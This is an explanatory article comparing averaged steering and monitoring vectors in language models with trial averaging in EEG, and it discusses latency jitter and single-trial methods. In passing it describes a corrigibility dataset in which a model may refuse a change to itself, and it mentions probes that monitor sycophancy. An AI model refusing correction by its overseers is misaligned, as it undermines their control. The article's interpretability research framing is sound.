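# What averaged steering directions miss when a language model responds differently to each input

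## Averaging in steering and in EEG

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state to change its behaviour, for instance to make it flatter its users less. Researchers usually find one by recording the model's internal state on many inputs that have some property and many that lack it, averaging each group, and subtracting the second average from the first. They can also use the resulting direction to detect the property, because a new input's internal state may lie further along it when the property is present.

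Brain researchers have relied on averaging for much longer. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single sound or picture is usually too small to see in the recording, so experimenters present the stimulus many times and average the recordings. In both fields, the average is easiest to interpret when individual cases vary around one common response.

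### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, which the layers then update one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between token positions, make the vector at the end of a sentence depend on the words before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for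 the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, each activation in the residual stream has 1,600 numbers, and in large models the count can reach the tens of thousands. A 40-token text in a model with 32 layers yields 1,280 such vectors. To get a single direction from these vectors, a researcher has to choose a layer and a token position.

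### The difference-of-means direction

The raw material is usually a set of contrast pairs: two inputs that match as closely as possible except for the property of interest. One question in a dataset on corrigibility, the willingness of a model to accept correction, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is to consent and option B is to refuse. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by "A", runs it again on the question followed by "B", and records the activation at the answer letter each time. Subtracting one from the other gives the activation difference for that pair. With a⁺ for the activation on the side that has the property and a⁻ for the other side, the difference-of-means direction over N pairs is

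v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻) = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* that the two expressions agree when the pairs are matched and equally weighted. The direction is also called mass-mean or DiffMean.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. In one pair, the activation is (4, 1) with the property and (1, 1) without it, a difference of (3, 0). In another pair, it is (2, 1) with the property and (1, −1) without it, a difference of (1, 2). The average of these differences is (2, 1), which points in a different direction from both. Subtracting the mean activation without the property, (1, 0), from the mean with it, (3, 1), gives the same result.

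The direction also depends on what each example is paired with. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues distinguish between pairing a glowing sentence about a film with a scathing one and pairing it with a neutral remark about the film's length. Both comparisons yield a vector for "positive sentiment", but the two vectors may differ. Free-text answers have no single answer letter to read activations from, so researchers must also choose which activations to use. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) combines the activations over the tokens of each response before averaging over pairs. If the activations are combined by taking their mean, the final vector is an average of averages.

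### Steering and monitoring with one vector

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to activations to push the model towards a behaviour. If h is the activation on a new input, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + βv

where β sets the strength and a negative β pushes the other way. The layers above then carry on from h′ as if the model had computed it. In the toy case, steering the activation (2, 2) with β = 1 gives (4, 3).

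Monitoring leaves the activation alone and measures it. The score is the projection of h onto v, in its simplest form the sum of the products of their entries:

s = h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

The new input's activation, (2, 2), scores 2×2 + 2×1 = 6. The mean activation with the property, (3, 1), scores 7 and the mean without it, (1, 0), scores 2. A threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, would classify the new input as having the property. In practice the threshold depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate.

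This kind of detector is a simple probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Many probes learn their direction by optimisation, for example with logistic regression, but a difference of means only requires computing the two averages.

Adding βv raises the score of every input by the same amount, β times the squared length of v, which is 5 points per unit of β in the toy case. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the same vector for scoring and steering. It computes the score by projecting the activation at layer 20, averaged over the response, onto the vector for a trait, and it steers by changing the activation at that same layer while the model plays games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also covers both monitoring and control. Its abstract includes sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate among the traits.

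### Origins of the methods

Four papers from mid to late 2023 introduced most of the vocabulary. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, published in June, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) described a method (ITI) for making a model answer more truthfully. They trained a probe on each attention head, kept the heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted the outputs of those heads as the model generated text. One of the directions they tried, the mass mean shift, ran from the mean output for false answers to the mean output for true ones. ITI raised Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

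In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described activation addition, which does not average over examples, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference, and added it to the residual stream. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

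Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference of means as a probe. They took simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", read the activation at the closing punctuation mark, and subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones. These mass-mean probes classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and interventions along their directions influenced the model's output more than interventions along logistic regression's directions. Marks and Tegmark also gave a corrected version for new data drawn from the same source as the training data. It multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around their class means, to adjust for other features that overlap with truth. The correction changes the probe's decision boundary, but the same boundary still applies to every input.

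Later work on steering most often builds on contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in December 2023 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They objected that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of varied pairs, which they argued "reduces noise in the steering vector".

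Every activation difference in a multiple-choice pair contains the contrast between the letters "A" and "B" as well as the contrast between behaviours. If "A" marks the wanted behaviour in half the pairs and "B" in the other half, the letter contrast is added as often as it is subtracted. Averaging then cancels the letter contrast to the extent that it is the same vector in every pair, and leaves the behaviour contrast.

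The published effects of CAA are averages too. On 50 held-out corrigibility questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer a mean probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the means were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy. A mean over 50 questions doesn't show whether steering changed the probability a little on all of them or a lot on some.

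### Event-related potentials

In an EEG experiment, a trial is one presentation of a stimulus and the recorded brain response. Averaging the EEG over trials aligned to an event, such as the onset of a sound, gives a voltage pattern called the event-related potential (ERP). Its peaks and troughs are called components. One of the best known is the P300, a positive wave that researchers commonly study with the oddball task, in which a rare target interrupts a stream of frequent stimuli. Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025) write in *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges* that the averages for targets and frequent stimuli differ in the P300 at around 350 milliseconds after onset.

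*Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks* (Depuydt, Criel and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical ERP dataset. Each of 71 healthy participants heard 150 short speech sounds, with one "g" for every four "b"s, and pressed a button at each "g". Twenty electrodes recorded the voltage 500 times a second, and each trial ran from 100 milliseconds before the sound to one second after it. A single trial is therefore a table of 20 electrodes by about 550 time points, and each participant's ERP for "g" is the entry-by-entry average of about 30 such tables.

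Averaging became practical in the 1950s. Woodman (2010) credits a 1954 paper by Dawson with averaging time-locked recordings to extract small voltage changes from much larger background EEG. Averaging is still needed because ERPs are not typically visible on a single trial, as Boudewyn, Luck and colleagues (2018) note in *How many trials does it take to get a significant ERP effect?* The components they studied range from 1–4 microvolts (millionths of a volt) for one that precedes a hand movement to 5–15 microvolts for one that follows an error.

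### Why noise falls with the square root of the number of trials

The case for averaging starts from a simple model of a trial. At a given electrode and time point, let the voltage on trial i be

xᵢ = r + nᵢ

where r is the brain's response, the same on every trial, and nᵢ is noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Averaging N trials leaves r untouched. If the noise on each trial is independent of the noise on the others, the variances add, so the sum of the noise terms has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which gives σ²/N. The standard deviation of the noise in the average is therefore

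σ/√N

Suppose a response is 5 microvolts and the noise on a single trial is 20 microvolts, four times as large. Averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 20/√100 = 2 microvolts, so the response is 2.5 times the noise. Halving the noise to 1 microvolt takes 400 trials. But participants grow tired and restless over more trials, and Boudewyn and colleagues warn that this adds noise.

Comparing two conditions is harder than measuring one, because the difference between two averages contains noise from both. With 30 rare sounds and 120 frequent ones, and the same 20 microvolts of noise per trial, the noise in the difference is √(400/30 + 400/120), or about 4.1 microvolts for one participant. Most of this noise comes from the rare sounds. Researchers often average again over participants, which reduces the noise further.

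For averaging to remove noise, the noise's independence across trials matters as much as the number of trials. Surgical teams monitor patients' nerve pathways by averaging brain responses to repeated stimulation, starting with perhaps 300 trials. The American Society of Neurophysiological Monitoring cautions in *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* that averaging does not effectively remove non-random noise from equipment such as X-ray imaging devices. Interference that recurs at the same time after each stimulus remains in the average, as the response does.

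### How the two procedures correspond

| EEG | Language model |
|---|---|
| Trial | Input |
| Time after the stimulus | Token position |
| Electrode | Activation dimension |
| Experimental condition, such as rare or frequent sound | Side of the contrast pair |

Subtracting the ERP for frequent sounds from the ERP for rare ones is the same arithmetic as subtracting mean(a⁻) from mean(a⁺). The two methods differ in some ways. For example, an electrode has a fixed place on the scalp, but Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, and the weights that use it, without changing the model's behaviour.

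The assumption behind the average carries over as well. For a steering vector it reads

aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ = v* + eᵢ

where v* is one true direction for the behaviour and eᵢ is whatever else differs in pair i. If the eᵢ are independent and average out to zero, more pairs bring v closer to v*, at the same 1/√N rate. Skukies and colleagues state the EEG version as the assumption that a "stationary" ERP exists on every single trial and that noise merely contaminates it. Depuydt and colleagues add that it often proves invalid in practice, because both the size and the timing of components vary from trial to trial.

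By the square-root law, an average becomes less noisy as N grows, whether or not any single trial resembles it. Suppose the brain produces a response of 10 microvolts on a random half of the trials and none on the rest. The average is again 5 microvolts. The variation in the response raises the scatter between trials from 20 to about 20.6 microvolts, so the noise in an average of 100 trials is 2.06 microvolts instead of 2. An experimenter who saw only the average and its error could hardly tell this brain from one that responds with 5 microvolts every time.

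Fedorov, Levichkina and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem while studying how signals from the internal organs reach the cortex. In *Assessment of a single trial impact on the amplitude*, they warn that responses in complex, higher-order networks may appear only under particular conditions. Steering has a similar problem. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found "anti-steerable" inputs, on which the vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour.

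## What trial averaging does to brain responses

The square-root law describes how fast averaging removes noise. The average that remains depends on how the responses themselves vary from trial to trial. They can vary in timing, size, shape and, for a rhythm, phase.

### Smearing

Latency jitter is variation from trial to trial in when a brain response occurs. Let r(t) be the waveform of the response, and suppose it arrives τᵢ milliseconds late on trial i, so that the voltage is r(t − τᵢ) plus noise. As the number of trials grows, the noise averages out and the average approaches

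r̄(t) = ∫ r(t − τ) p(τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the distribution of latencies. This operation is a convolution: it puts a copy of the waveform at every latency, weights each copy by how often that latency occurs, and adds them up. Ouyang, Sommer and Zhou (2016), in *Reconstructing ERP amplitude effects after compensating for trial-to-trial latency jitter*, illustrate it with a component that follows the participant's reaction time. In an average aligned to the stimulus, that component becomes its own convolution with the distribution of reaction times. Adding more trials only gives a cleaner picture of the smeared waveform.

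The effect on the peak is easy to calculate if the waveform is a Gaussian curve of height A and width s (its standard deviation), and the latencies follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation j. The average is then also Gaussian. The variances add, so its width is √(s² + j²). Its area is the same as the area of a single response, because every copy has that area and the weights sum to one. A Gaussian of height A and width s has area A·s·√(2π), so a wider curve with the same area must be lower:

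peak of the average = A · s / √(s² + j²)

Suppose the brain produces a response 10 microvolts high and 50 ms wide on every trial in two conditions, and only the jitter differs. With 25 ms of jitter, the average peaks at 10 × 50/√(50² + 25²), or about 8.9 microvolts. With 100 ms, it peaks at 10 × 50/√(50² + 100²), or about 4.5 microvolts. An experimenter who compared the two peaks would conclude that the response was half as strong in the second condition.

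Jitter can also hide a real difference. If the responses are 10 and 11 microvolts and both conditions have 100 ms of jitter, the peaks of the averages are about 4.5 and 4.9 microvolts. The difference shrinks from 1 microvolt to 0.45 while the background noise stays the same, so detecting it takes about five times as many trials. Ouyang and colleagues simulated 20 participants with 100 trials per condition and responses of 10 and 11 units. As they raised the jitter and the noise, the difference between conditions stopped being statistically significant.

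The amount of jitter in real recordings differs between components. In *Latency variability and temporal interrelationships of the auditory event-related potentials*, Michalewski, Prasher and Starr (1986) measured it in 12 adults who listened for rare high tones among frequent low ones. They slid a template of each component along every trial and took the position of the best match as the latency. The latency of the N1, a negative peak about 90 ms after the tone, had an average within-person standard deviation of 16 to 19 ms, depending on the electrode. For the P3, another name for the P300, it was 46 to 52 ms.

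When Michalewski and colleagues aligned the trials by these latencies before averaging, the P3 at the electrode over the parietal cortex rose from 15.7 to 18.6 microvolts. The N1 at the same electrode rose by about the same proportion, from 6.9 to 8.2 microvolts, despite its smaller jitter. This is probably because the loss in the formula depends on the ratio of j to s, and the N1 is a much narrower wave.

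Some of the measured jitter is measurement error. Michalewski and colleagues tested their method on simulated trials with a P3 at exactly 300 ms. The estimated latencies still had a standard deviation of 7 to 22 ms when the P3 was as large as the background activity, and 18 to 32 ms when it was half as large. Because independent variances add, a measured jitter of 50 ms with an error of 22 ms would still include about 45 ms of true jitter.

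### False differences between conditions

The error negativity is a negative peak that appears up to about 100 ms after a person makes a mistake. It is larger when experimenters ask participants for accuracy rather than speed. The usual explanation is that people process their errors more thoroughly when errors matter more. Mattes, Porth and colleagues (2023), in *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions*, tested whether averaging across trials could produce the difference instead.

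The analysis used recordings from 52 people who judged whether the middle one of three digits was odd or even. Each person did 400 trials under a speed instruction, then 400 under an accuracy instruction. The average error negativity peaked at −8.4 microvolts under the speed instruction and −13.1 under the accuracy instruction. Single-trial latencies varied more under the speed instruction, with a standard deviation of 34 ms against 28 ms, which would flatten the average for that condition more.

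A second artifact came from noise. Participants made about 87 errors under the speed instruction but only 27 under the accuracy instruction, so more noise remained in the accuracy averages. Mattes and colleagues, like many ERP researchers, defined the peak as the most negative point in a time window, and that point tends to fall further below the true response when the waveform is noisier. Both artifacts therefore make the error negativity look larger under the accuracy instruction.

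Mattes and colleagues then estimated the effect of the instruction in a series of regressions, in units of standard deviations:

| Statistical control for | Effect of accuracy instruction | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.72 | < 0.001 |
| Noise | −0.48 | 0.002 |
| Jitter | −0.35 | 0.015 |
| Noise and jitter | −0.06 | 0.681 |

Accounting for jitter alone did not remove the difference. By a rough estimate from the Gaussian formula, raising the jitter from 28 to 34 ms lowers the peak by at most 20%, and by nearly that much only if the wave is very narrow. The observed peak was 36% lower. Noise must account for much of the rest, unless some of the difference is real. Mattes and colleagues caution that the last result does not rule out an effect of the instruction, because their sample may have been too small to detect a weaker one. Everyone in the analysis also did the speed blocks first, so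 practice and fatigue changed together with the instruction.

The extra jitter may be informative about the brain. Mattes and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure often press the button before they have finished choosing, which would delay the monitoring of the response by a different amount on each trial. In that case, the instruction changes how consistently the steps of processing are timed across trials, while the depth of error processing could be the same.

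The same problem affects comparisons between groups of people. In *Reduced visual evoked potential amplitude in autism spectrum disorder, a variability effect?*, Kovarski, Malvy and colleagues (2019) showed a reversing checkerboard to 18 autistic and 18 typically developing children. Both groups had an average age of about seven and a half. They measured the P100, a positive peak over the back of the head about 100 ms after each reversal. Its amplitude at the right occipital electrode averaged 8.3 microvolts in the autistic children and 14.3 in the typically developing children.

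The single trials were less consistent in the autistic group. The voltage around 100 ms was positive on significantly more than half of the trials in 78% of the typically developing children, but in only 44% of the autistic children. The 8 autistic children with consistent trials had an average P100 of 11.7 microvolts at that electrode, while the 10 with inconsistent trials had 5.6. Latencies also varied more in the autistic group.

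Kovarski and colleagues recalculated the averages twice, once using only trials with a positive response and once leaving out the 15% of trials with the earliest peaks and the 15% with the latest. The overall group difference was no longer significant in either case, and they concluded that variability between trials was the sole cause of the smaller P100. But an interaction between group and electrode remained. Only the typically developing children had a larger P100 at the middle and right electrodes than at the left one.

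The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a response that is smaller but perfectly regular also produces fewer positive trials. Suppose the noise on a single trial is 15 microvolts and there is no jitter. A response of 14 microvolts gives a positive voltage on about 82% of trials, and a response of 8 microvolts on about 70%. Keeping only the positive trials raises the two averages to about 18.7 and 15.4 microvolts, so selection alone cuts the gap from 6 microvolts to 3.3. Noise also shifts the apparent peak of a small response more than that of a large one, so the small response's latency looks more variable.

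Another of their measurements is less favourable to the jitter explanation. When Kovarski and colleagues measured the peak on each trial at the right electrode, the peaks averaged 15.3 microvolts for the autistic children and 19.7 for the others. That gap of 4.4 microvolts is about three quarters of the original 6. It was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 18 children in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. Jitter probably explains part of the smaller P100, but we can't tell from this study how much.

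The effect of latency jitter has to be checked for each comparison. The average P300 gets smaller with age, and if older people's latencies vary more, the averages would shrink even if each single response stayed the same size. Walhovd and colleagues (2008) tested this in *P300 amplitude age reductions are not caused by latency jitter*, using a visual oddball task with 133 healthy adults aged 20 to 88. They estimated and corrected the jitter by maximum likelihood, and the correlations between age and the two parts of the P300, the P3a and P3b, did not change significantly. People with schizophrenia also have smaller P300s, and Ouyang and colleagues consider jitter a possible partial explanation because patients' reaction times are more variable.

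### Steps that average to a ramp

When the timing of a response varies from trial to trial, averaging makes a brief wave lower and wider, and it can make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second, then jumps to 40 times a second and stays there. If the jump is equally likely at any moment between 200 and 700 ms, it has happened on a fifth of the trials by 300 ms and on half of them by 450 ms. The average firing rate therefore climbs in a straight line from 10 to 40. At 450 ms the average is 25, although the neuron fires at either 10 or 40 on every trial.

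Neuroscientists disagree about whether this happens in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex, when monkeys make decisions. They study the question with electrodes inside the brain that record spikes, the electrical pulses of single neurons. EEG combines the activity of very many neurons, so the spike recordings don't settle what any ERP component consists of, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same for both.

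In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement to one of two targets. The firing rates of many LIP neurons, averaged over trials, gradually rise before the monkey chooses one target and fall before it chooses the other. The common interpretation is that these neurons add up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. In the drift-diffusion model of this process, the total rises or falls on average but also fluctuates at random, because each piece of evidence is noisy.

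Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared the ramping model with one in which the firing rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time. They fitted both models to the spikes of 40 neurons whose average responses showed ramps. The stepping model fitted 31 of them better. There was strong evidence for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

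Both models reproduced the average responses fairly well, so the averages alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them. The stepping model explained 94% of the variance in the average rates, and the ramping model explained 78%. They differed more in how well they reproduced the variability around the average. The stepping model explained 40% of the changes in that variability, while the ramping model did worse than a constant would have. In the example above, the variability from stepping is greatest at 450 ms, when half the trials are at 10 and half at 40, and falls as the remaining trials jump. Under drift-diffusion, random fluctuations accumulate, so variability grows with time until the threshold limits it.

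Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could put its jump anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model had to start adding up evidence at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used between 70 and 300 ms of evidence in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 ms. If short ramps start at varying times, the stepping model may fit them better than the ramping model, even though no neuron steps.

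They also cited experiments in which monkeys could respond as soon as they had decided. Researchers can align the spikes from these trials to the response, which should make steps at the moment of decision obvious. In those recordings, neurons did not stay in a neutral state until the end of long trials. In another task, the evidence came as a sequence of shapes, and the firing rate changed by a graded amount after each one. A neuron that steps only once would respond less to later shapes, because it would more often have stepped already, but this did not happen.

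Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) that they had not made the claims these points addressed. They had found that stepping described the spikes of most of the neurons better than the drift-diffusion model they tested. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because fitting the data better than one version of a model does not settle whether the brain decides by stepping. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, extended both models and found that each fitted a substantial fraction of the neurons better than the other did.

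A single neuron fires too few spikes in one trial to show its firing rate directly. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys. They combined the neurons into one signal per trial, which let them average over neurons instead of trials. This signal wandered up and down on single trials but formed the familiar ramp when averaged over trials. Its variance and its correlation over time closely matched those of drift-diffusion.

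This is good evidence that the population as a whole accumulates evidence gradually, but weaker evidence about individual neurons, because a population could ramp on a single trial if its neurons stepped at different times, as Latimer and colleagues had already pointed out. On either account, individual trials contain a jump or an irregular path rather than the smooth ramp seen in the trial average. *Cause for pause* (2016), a critique of the stepping result, points out that an average of steps at different times could be indistinguishable from an average of drift-diffusion paths.

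### Rhythms that cancel

The EEG contains ongoing rhythms, such as the alpha rhythm at about 10 cycles a second. Suppose a rhythm has amplitude A on every trial but is at a random point in its cycle when the stimulus appears. Peaks on some trials then coincide with troughs on others, and the average tends to zero. In general, the average has amplitude A·R, where R measures how well the phases agree. R is 0 when the phases are spread evenly around the cycle and 1 when they are all the same.

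A rhythmic response is therefore much more sensitive to jitter than a single wave. For a rhythm of frequency f and Gaussian jitter j,

R = exp(−(2πfj)²/2)

With 25 ms of jitter, the average keeps only 29% of the amplitude of a rhythm at 10 cycles a second, compared with 89% for the 50 ms wave in the earlier example. With 50 ms of jitter, it keeps less than 1%, so a strong rhythmic response could occur on every trial and be almost absent from the ERP.

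Averaging can also produce an event-related potential (ERP) without any additional brain activity. A stimulus may only shift an ongoing rhythm to the same phase on every trial, which researchers call phase resetting. Before the stimulus, the phases vary randomly across trials, so the rhythm cancels out and the average is flat. Afterwards the phases match, so the average shows a wave even though the rhythm is no stronger. The traditional account is instead that the stimulus evokes a new response, which adds to unrelated background activity.

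Makeig, Westerfield and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Brain Sources of Visual Evoked Responses*, concluded that partial phase resetting of ongoing brain processes generated most of the ERP they studied. They recorded EEG from people doing a visual attention task and analysed the responses to non-target stimuli. They separated the single-trial data with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources in mixed signals, and found that at least eight classes of these ongoing processes contributed to the ERP, including several alpha rhythms. They did not rule out added activity; Jones (2002) notes in a commentary that they thought ERPs in general might combine phase resetting with increases in energy.

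Shah, Bressler and colleagues (2003), in *Neural Dynamics Underlying Event-Related Potentials*, replied with recordings from inside the visual cortex of two macaques. They set out what each account predicts on single trials. Pure phase resetting requires a rhythm at the ERP's main frequency before the stimulus and no increase in power (the squared amplitude of the signal) afterwards. An evoked response adds power and doesn't require a prior rhythm.

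Shah and colleagues found that power increased after the stimulus in all eight recording sessions, four in the primary visual cortex and four in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. In the primary visual cortex, it increased at every frequency they examined. Phases also became more consistent across trials, but they explained that this doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because adding the same wave to a random background on every trial also makes phases more consistent. They concluded that evoked responses were the main source of the ERP in these areas. Resetting might contribute more at later stages, since the inferotemporal cortex had about twice as much activity at the relevant frequency before the stimulus as the primary visual cortex did.

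Shah and colleagues criticised Makeig and colleagues for not testing whether power rose at the ERP's main frequency. A later study from Makeig's group, *Electroencephalographic Brain Dynamics Following Manually Responded Visual Targets*, compared power for a group of alpha components. After the stimulus, the trial average of these components showed a train of waves at about 10 cycles a second, but their mean alpha power did not increase. The group interpreted this as partial phase resetting.

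However, the power test is weaker for scalp recordings than it looks. Suppose the alpha rhythm has an amplitude of 10 microvolts and the stimulus evokes a 3 microvolt wave at the same frequency. On some trials the two add, and on others they partly cancel. Mean power rises by only 9%, from 10² = 100 to 10² + 3² = 109, while the average contains the full 3 microvolt wave. If the stimulus also weakens the ongoing rhythm by about 5%, mean power doesn't change. Partial resetting with R = 0.3 gives the same average and the same power. The power increases in the monkey recordings are harder to explain by resetting, but those recordings come from a different species and from individual patches of cortex.

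Neither account has prevailed. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Event-Related Changes in the EEG* finds neither entirely satisfactory and notes that they are compatible. One of its objections to the evoked account is that a sum of enough evoked responses can fit an ERP of any shape, so the shape of an ERP can't be evidence against the account. *Multiple mechanisms link prestimulus neural oscillations to sensory responses* considers a third possibility, a shift in the baseline around which a rhythm fluctuates. Averages are hard to interpret in practice because a wave in the ERP may reflect new activity, a change in the timing of existing activity, or both.

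### Which measures survive jitter

Jitter preserves the area under a response, so measures based on area are safer than the peak. The most common is mean amplitude, the average voltage over a fixed time window. Averaging over trials and then over the window gives the same number as averaging in the opposite order. The peak of an average, however, is usually lower than the average of the single-trial peaks.

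The window has to be wide enough to contain the response on nearly every trial. For the two conditions with identical 10 microvolt responses, windows centred on the mean latency give these values in microvolts:

| Measure | 25 ms jitter | 100 ms jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean over 100 ms | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Mean over 300 ms | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Mean over 600 ms | 2.1 | 2.1 |

A 100 ms window barely reduces the false difference, a 300 ms window reduces it from 50% to 17%, and a 600 ms window almost removes it. The simulation by Ouyang and colleagues shows the same limitation. They measured mean amplitude over a 300 ms window, but their simulated response was also 300 ms long, so any jitter pushed part of it outside the window.

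Wide windows also capture other components. In the recordings by Michalewski and colleagues, the N1, P2, N2 and P3 at the parietal electrode came at about 91, 171, 244 and 327 ms. A 600 ms window centred on the P3 would include all four, and the negative components would partly cancel the positive ones. A difference in any of them could then look like a difference in the P3. Realigning the trials before averaging can recover the peak without such a wide window, but it requires estimating each trial's latency from noisy data.

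Averaging over a window also makes the measure less sensitive to leftover noise. When Mattes and colleagues replaced the peak of the error negativity with the mean over about 40 ms on each side, the effect of the instruction fell from 0.72 to 0.51 standard deviations. That window still moves with the peak, so it protects less against this noise than a fixed window would.

Mean amplitude can't show whether the response occurs on every trial. Yabe (1998), in *Median method for eliminating infrequent artifacts*, proposed taking the median voltage across trials at each time point instead of the mean, and tested this on simulated sets of 30 trials in which only some contained a 20 microvolt signal. With little noise, the median is close to 20 microvolts when more than half the trials contain the signal, and close to zero when fewer than half do. As the noise grows, the median approaches the mean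 and loses this advantage. Yabe also found that the median shrank less than the mean when the signal's timing varied between trials.

Averaging over a wide time window loses even more of a rhythm, because the positive and negative halves of each cycle cancel. Experimenters can preserve the rhythm's power by computing it on each trial before averaging, because squaring removes the sign. The resulting average also includes background power, so researchers compare it with power in the period before the stimulus, as Shah and colleagues did.

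## Single-trial EEG methods and their errors

To realign trials before averaging, researchers need to know when the response occurred on each one. A single-trial method estimates this timing from the trial itself, and sometimes also estimates the response's size and shape. Because the response is usually smaller than the background EEG, part of every estimate comes from noise.

### Woody's adaptive filter

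Woody (1967), in *Characterization of an adaptive filter*, introduced a method that Depuydt and colleagues count among the most widely used today. It assumes that the response has the same shape on every trial and that only its timing varies. It has five steps:

1. Average the trials, aligned to the stimulus. This average is the first template, m(t).
2. Slide each trial xᵢ past the template and score the match at every shift τ with the cross-correlation, cᵢ(τ) = Σ m(t)·xᵢ(t + τ), summed over time points.
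3. Take the shift with the highest score as the trial's latency relative to the template, and move the trial back by that amount.
4. Average the shifted trials to get a new template.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the latencies settle.

Suppose three trials contain the same wave, which measures 3, 9 and 3 microvolts at successive time points. It arrives one point early in the first trial, on time in the second and one point late in the third. The average is 1, 4, 5, 4, 1, which is wider than the real wave and peaks at 5 instead of 9. With this average as the template, the first trial scores 3×1 + 9×4 + 3×5 = 54 in its original position, 3×4 + 9×5 + 3×4 = 69 when moved one point later, and 54 again when moved two points later. The method therefore moves the first trial one point later and the third one point earlier, and the new average is 3, 9, 3.

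Noisy recordings need more precautions. *Response-Related Potentials during Semantic Priming* kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 6 Hz to remove the alpha rhythm, which could otherwise produce a good match every 100 ms or so. It used each trial's reaction time as the first guess at its P300 latency and averaged the one-second segments of EEG around those times to make the template. It then searched each trial for the best match between 350 and 900 ms after the stimulus, and repeated the matching and averaging four times.

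Repetition helps only if most of the shifts are roughly right. Depuydt and colleagues warn that latency errors deform the next template, which can cause larger errors in the next round. Woody's original method also uses a single electrode, although a response usually reaches several. Some later versions average the match scores over electrodes before choosing a shift.

### Separating components with different timing

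Early components vary less in timing than the P300, so aligning whole trials to the P300 smears the early components in the average. Ouyang and colleagues address this with residue iteration decomposition (RIDE), which splits the EEG into three parts. S occurs at a fixed delay after the stimulus, R occurs at a fixed time relative to the button press, and C, which usually includes the P300, varies in timing from trial to trial.

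RIDE takes the timing of S from the stimulus and the timing of R from the button press. It first estimates the timing of C by matching each trial to the average, as Woody's method does, and then refines that estimate with two nested loops.

The inner loop separates the waveforms, starting with S, C and R all at zero. To estimate S, it subtracts the current C and R from every trial, aligns what is left to the stimulus, and takes the median across trials at each time point. It estimates C and R in the same way, and repeats the cycle until the waveforms barely change. The outer loop then subtracts S and R from every trial, matches the remainder to C to improve the latency estimates, and returns to the inner loop. When both loops have converged, RIDE places each part at its median latency and adds them to reconstruct the ERP.

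Ouyang and colleagues applied this method to five published datasets. The largest peaks rose by about 2 microvolts on average, but the effect on comparisons between conditions varied. In one experiment, 18 Chinese speakers read normal sentences and sentences with errors in both meaning and grammar. The difference in the P600, a late positive wave that grammatical errors can elicit, was barely significant in the ordinary average but highly significant in the reconstruction.

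The opposite happened in an experiment on word recognition, where a late positive component differed between positive and negative words in the ordinary average, but not significantly in the reconstruction. The latency of C had a standard deviation of 109 ms for positive words and 122 ms for negative ones, and Ouyang and colleagues attribute most of the original difference to the greater variation for negative words. However, the Gaussian formula for smearing implies that this extra jitter would lower the peak by at most 11%, so it could explain only a small difference. The correction may also have made a real difference harder to detect, because the estimated latencies contain errors.

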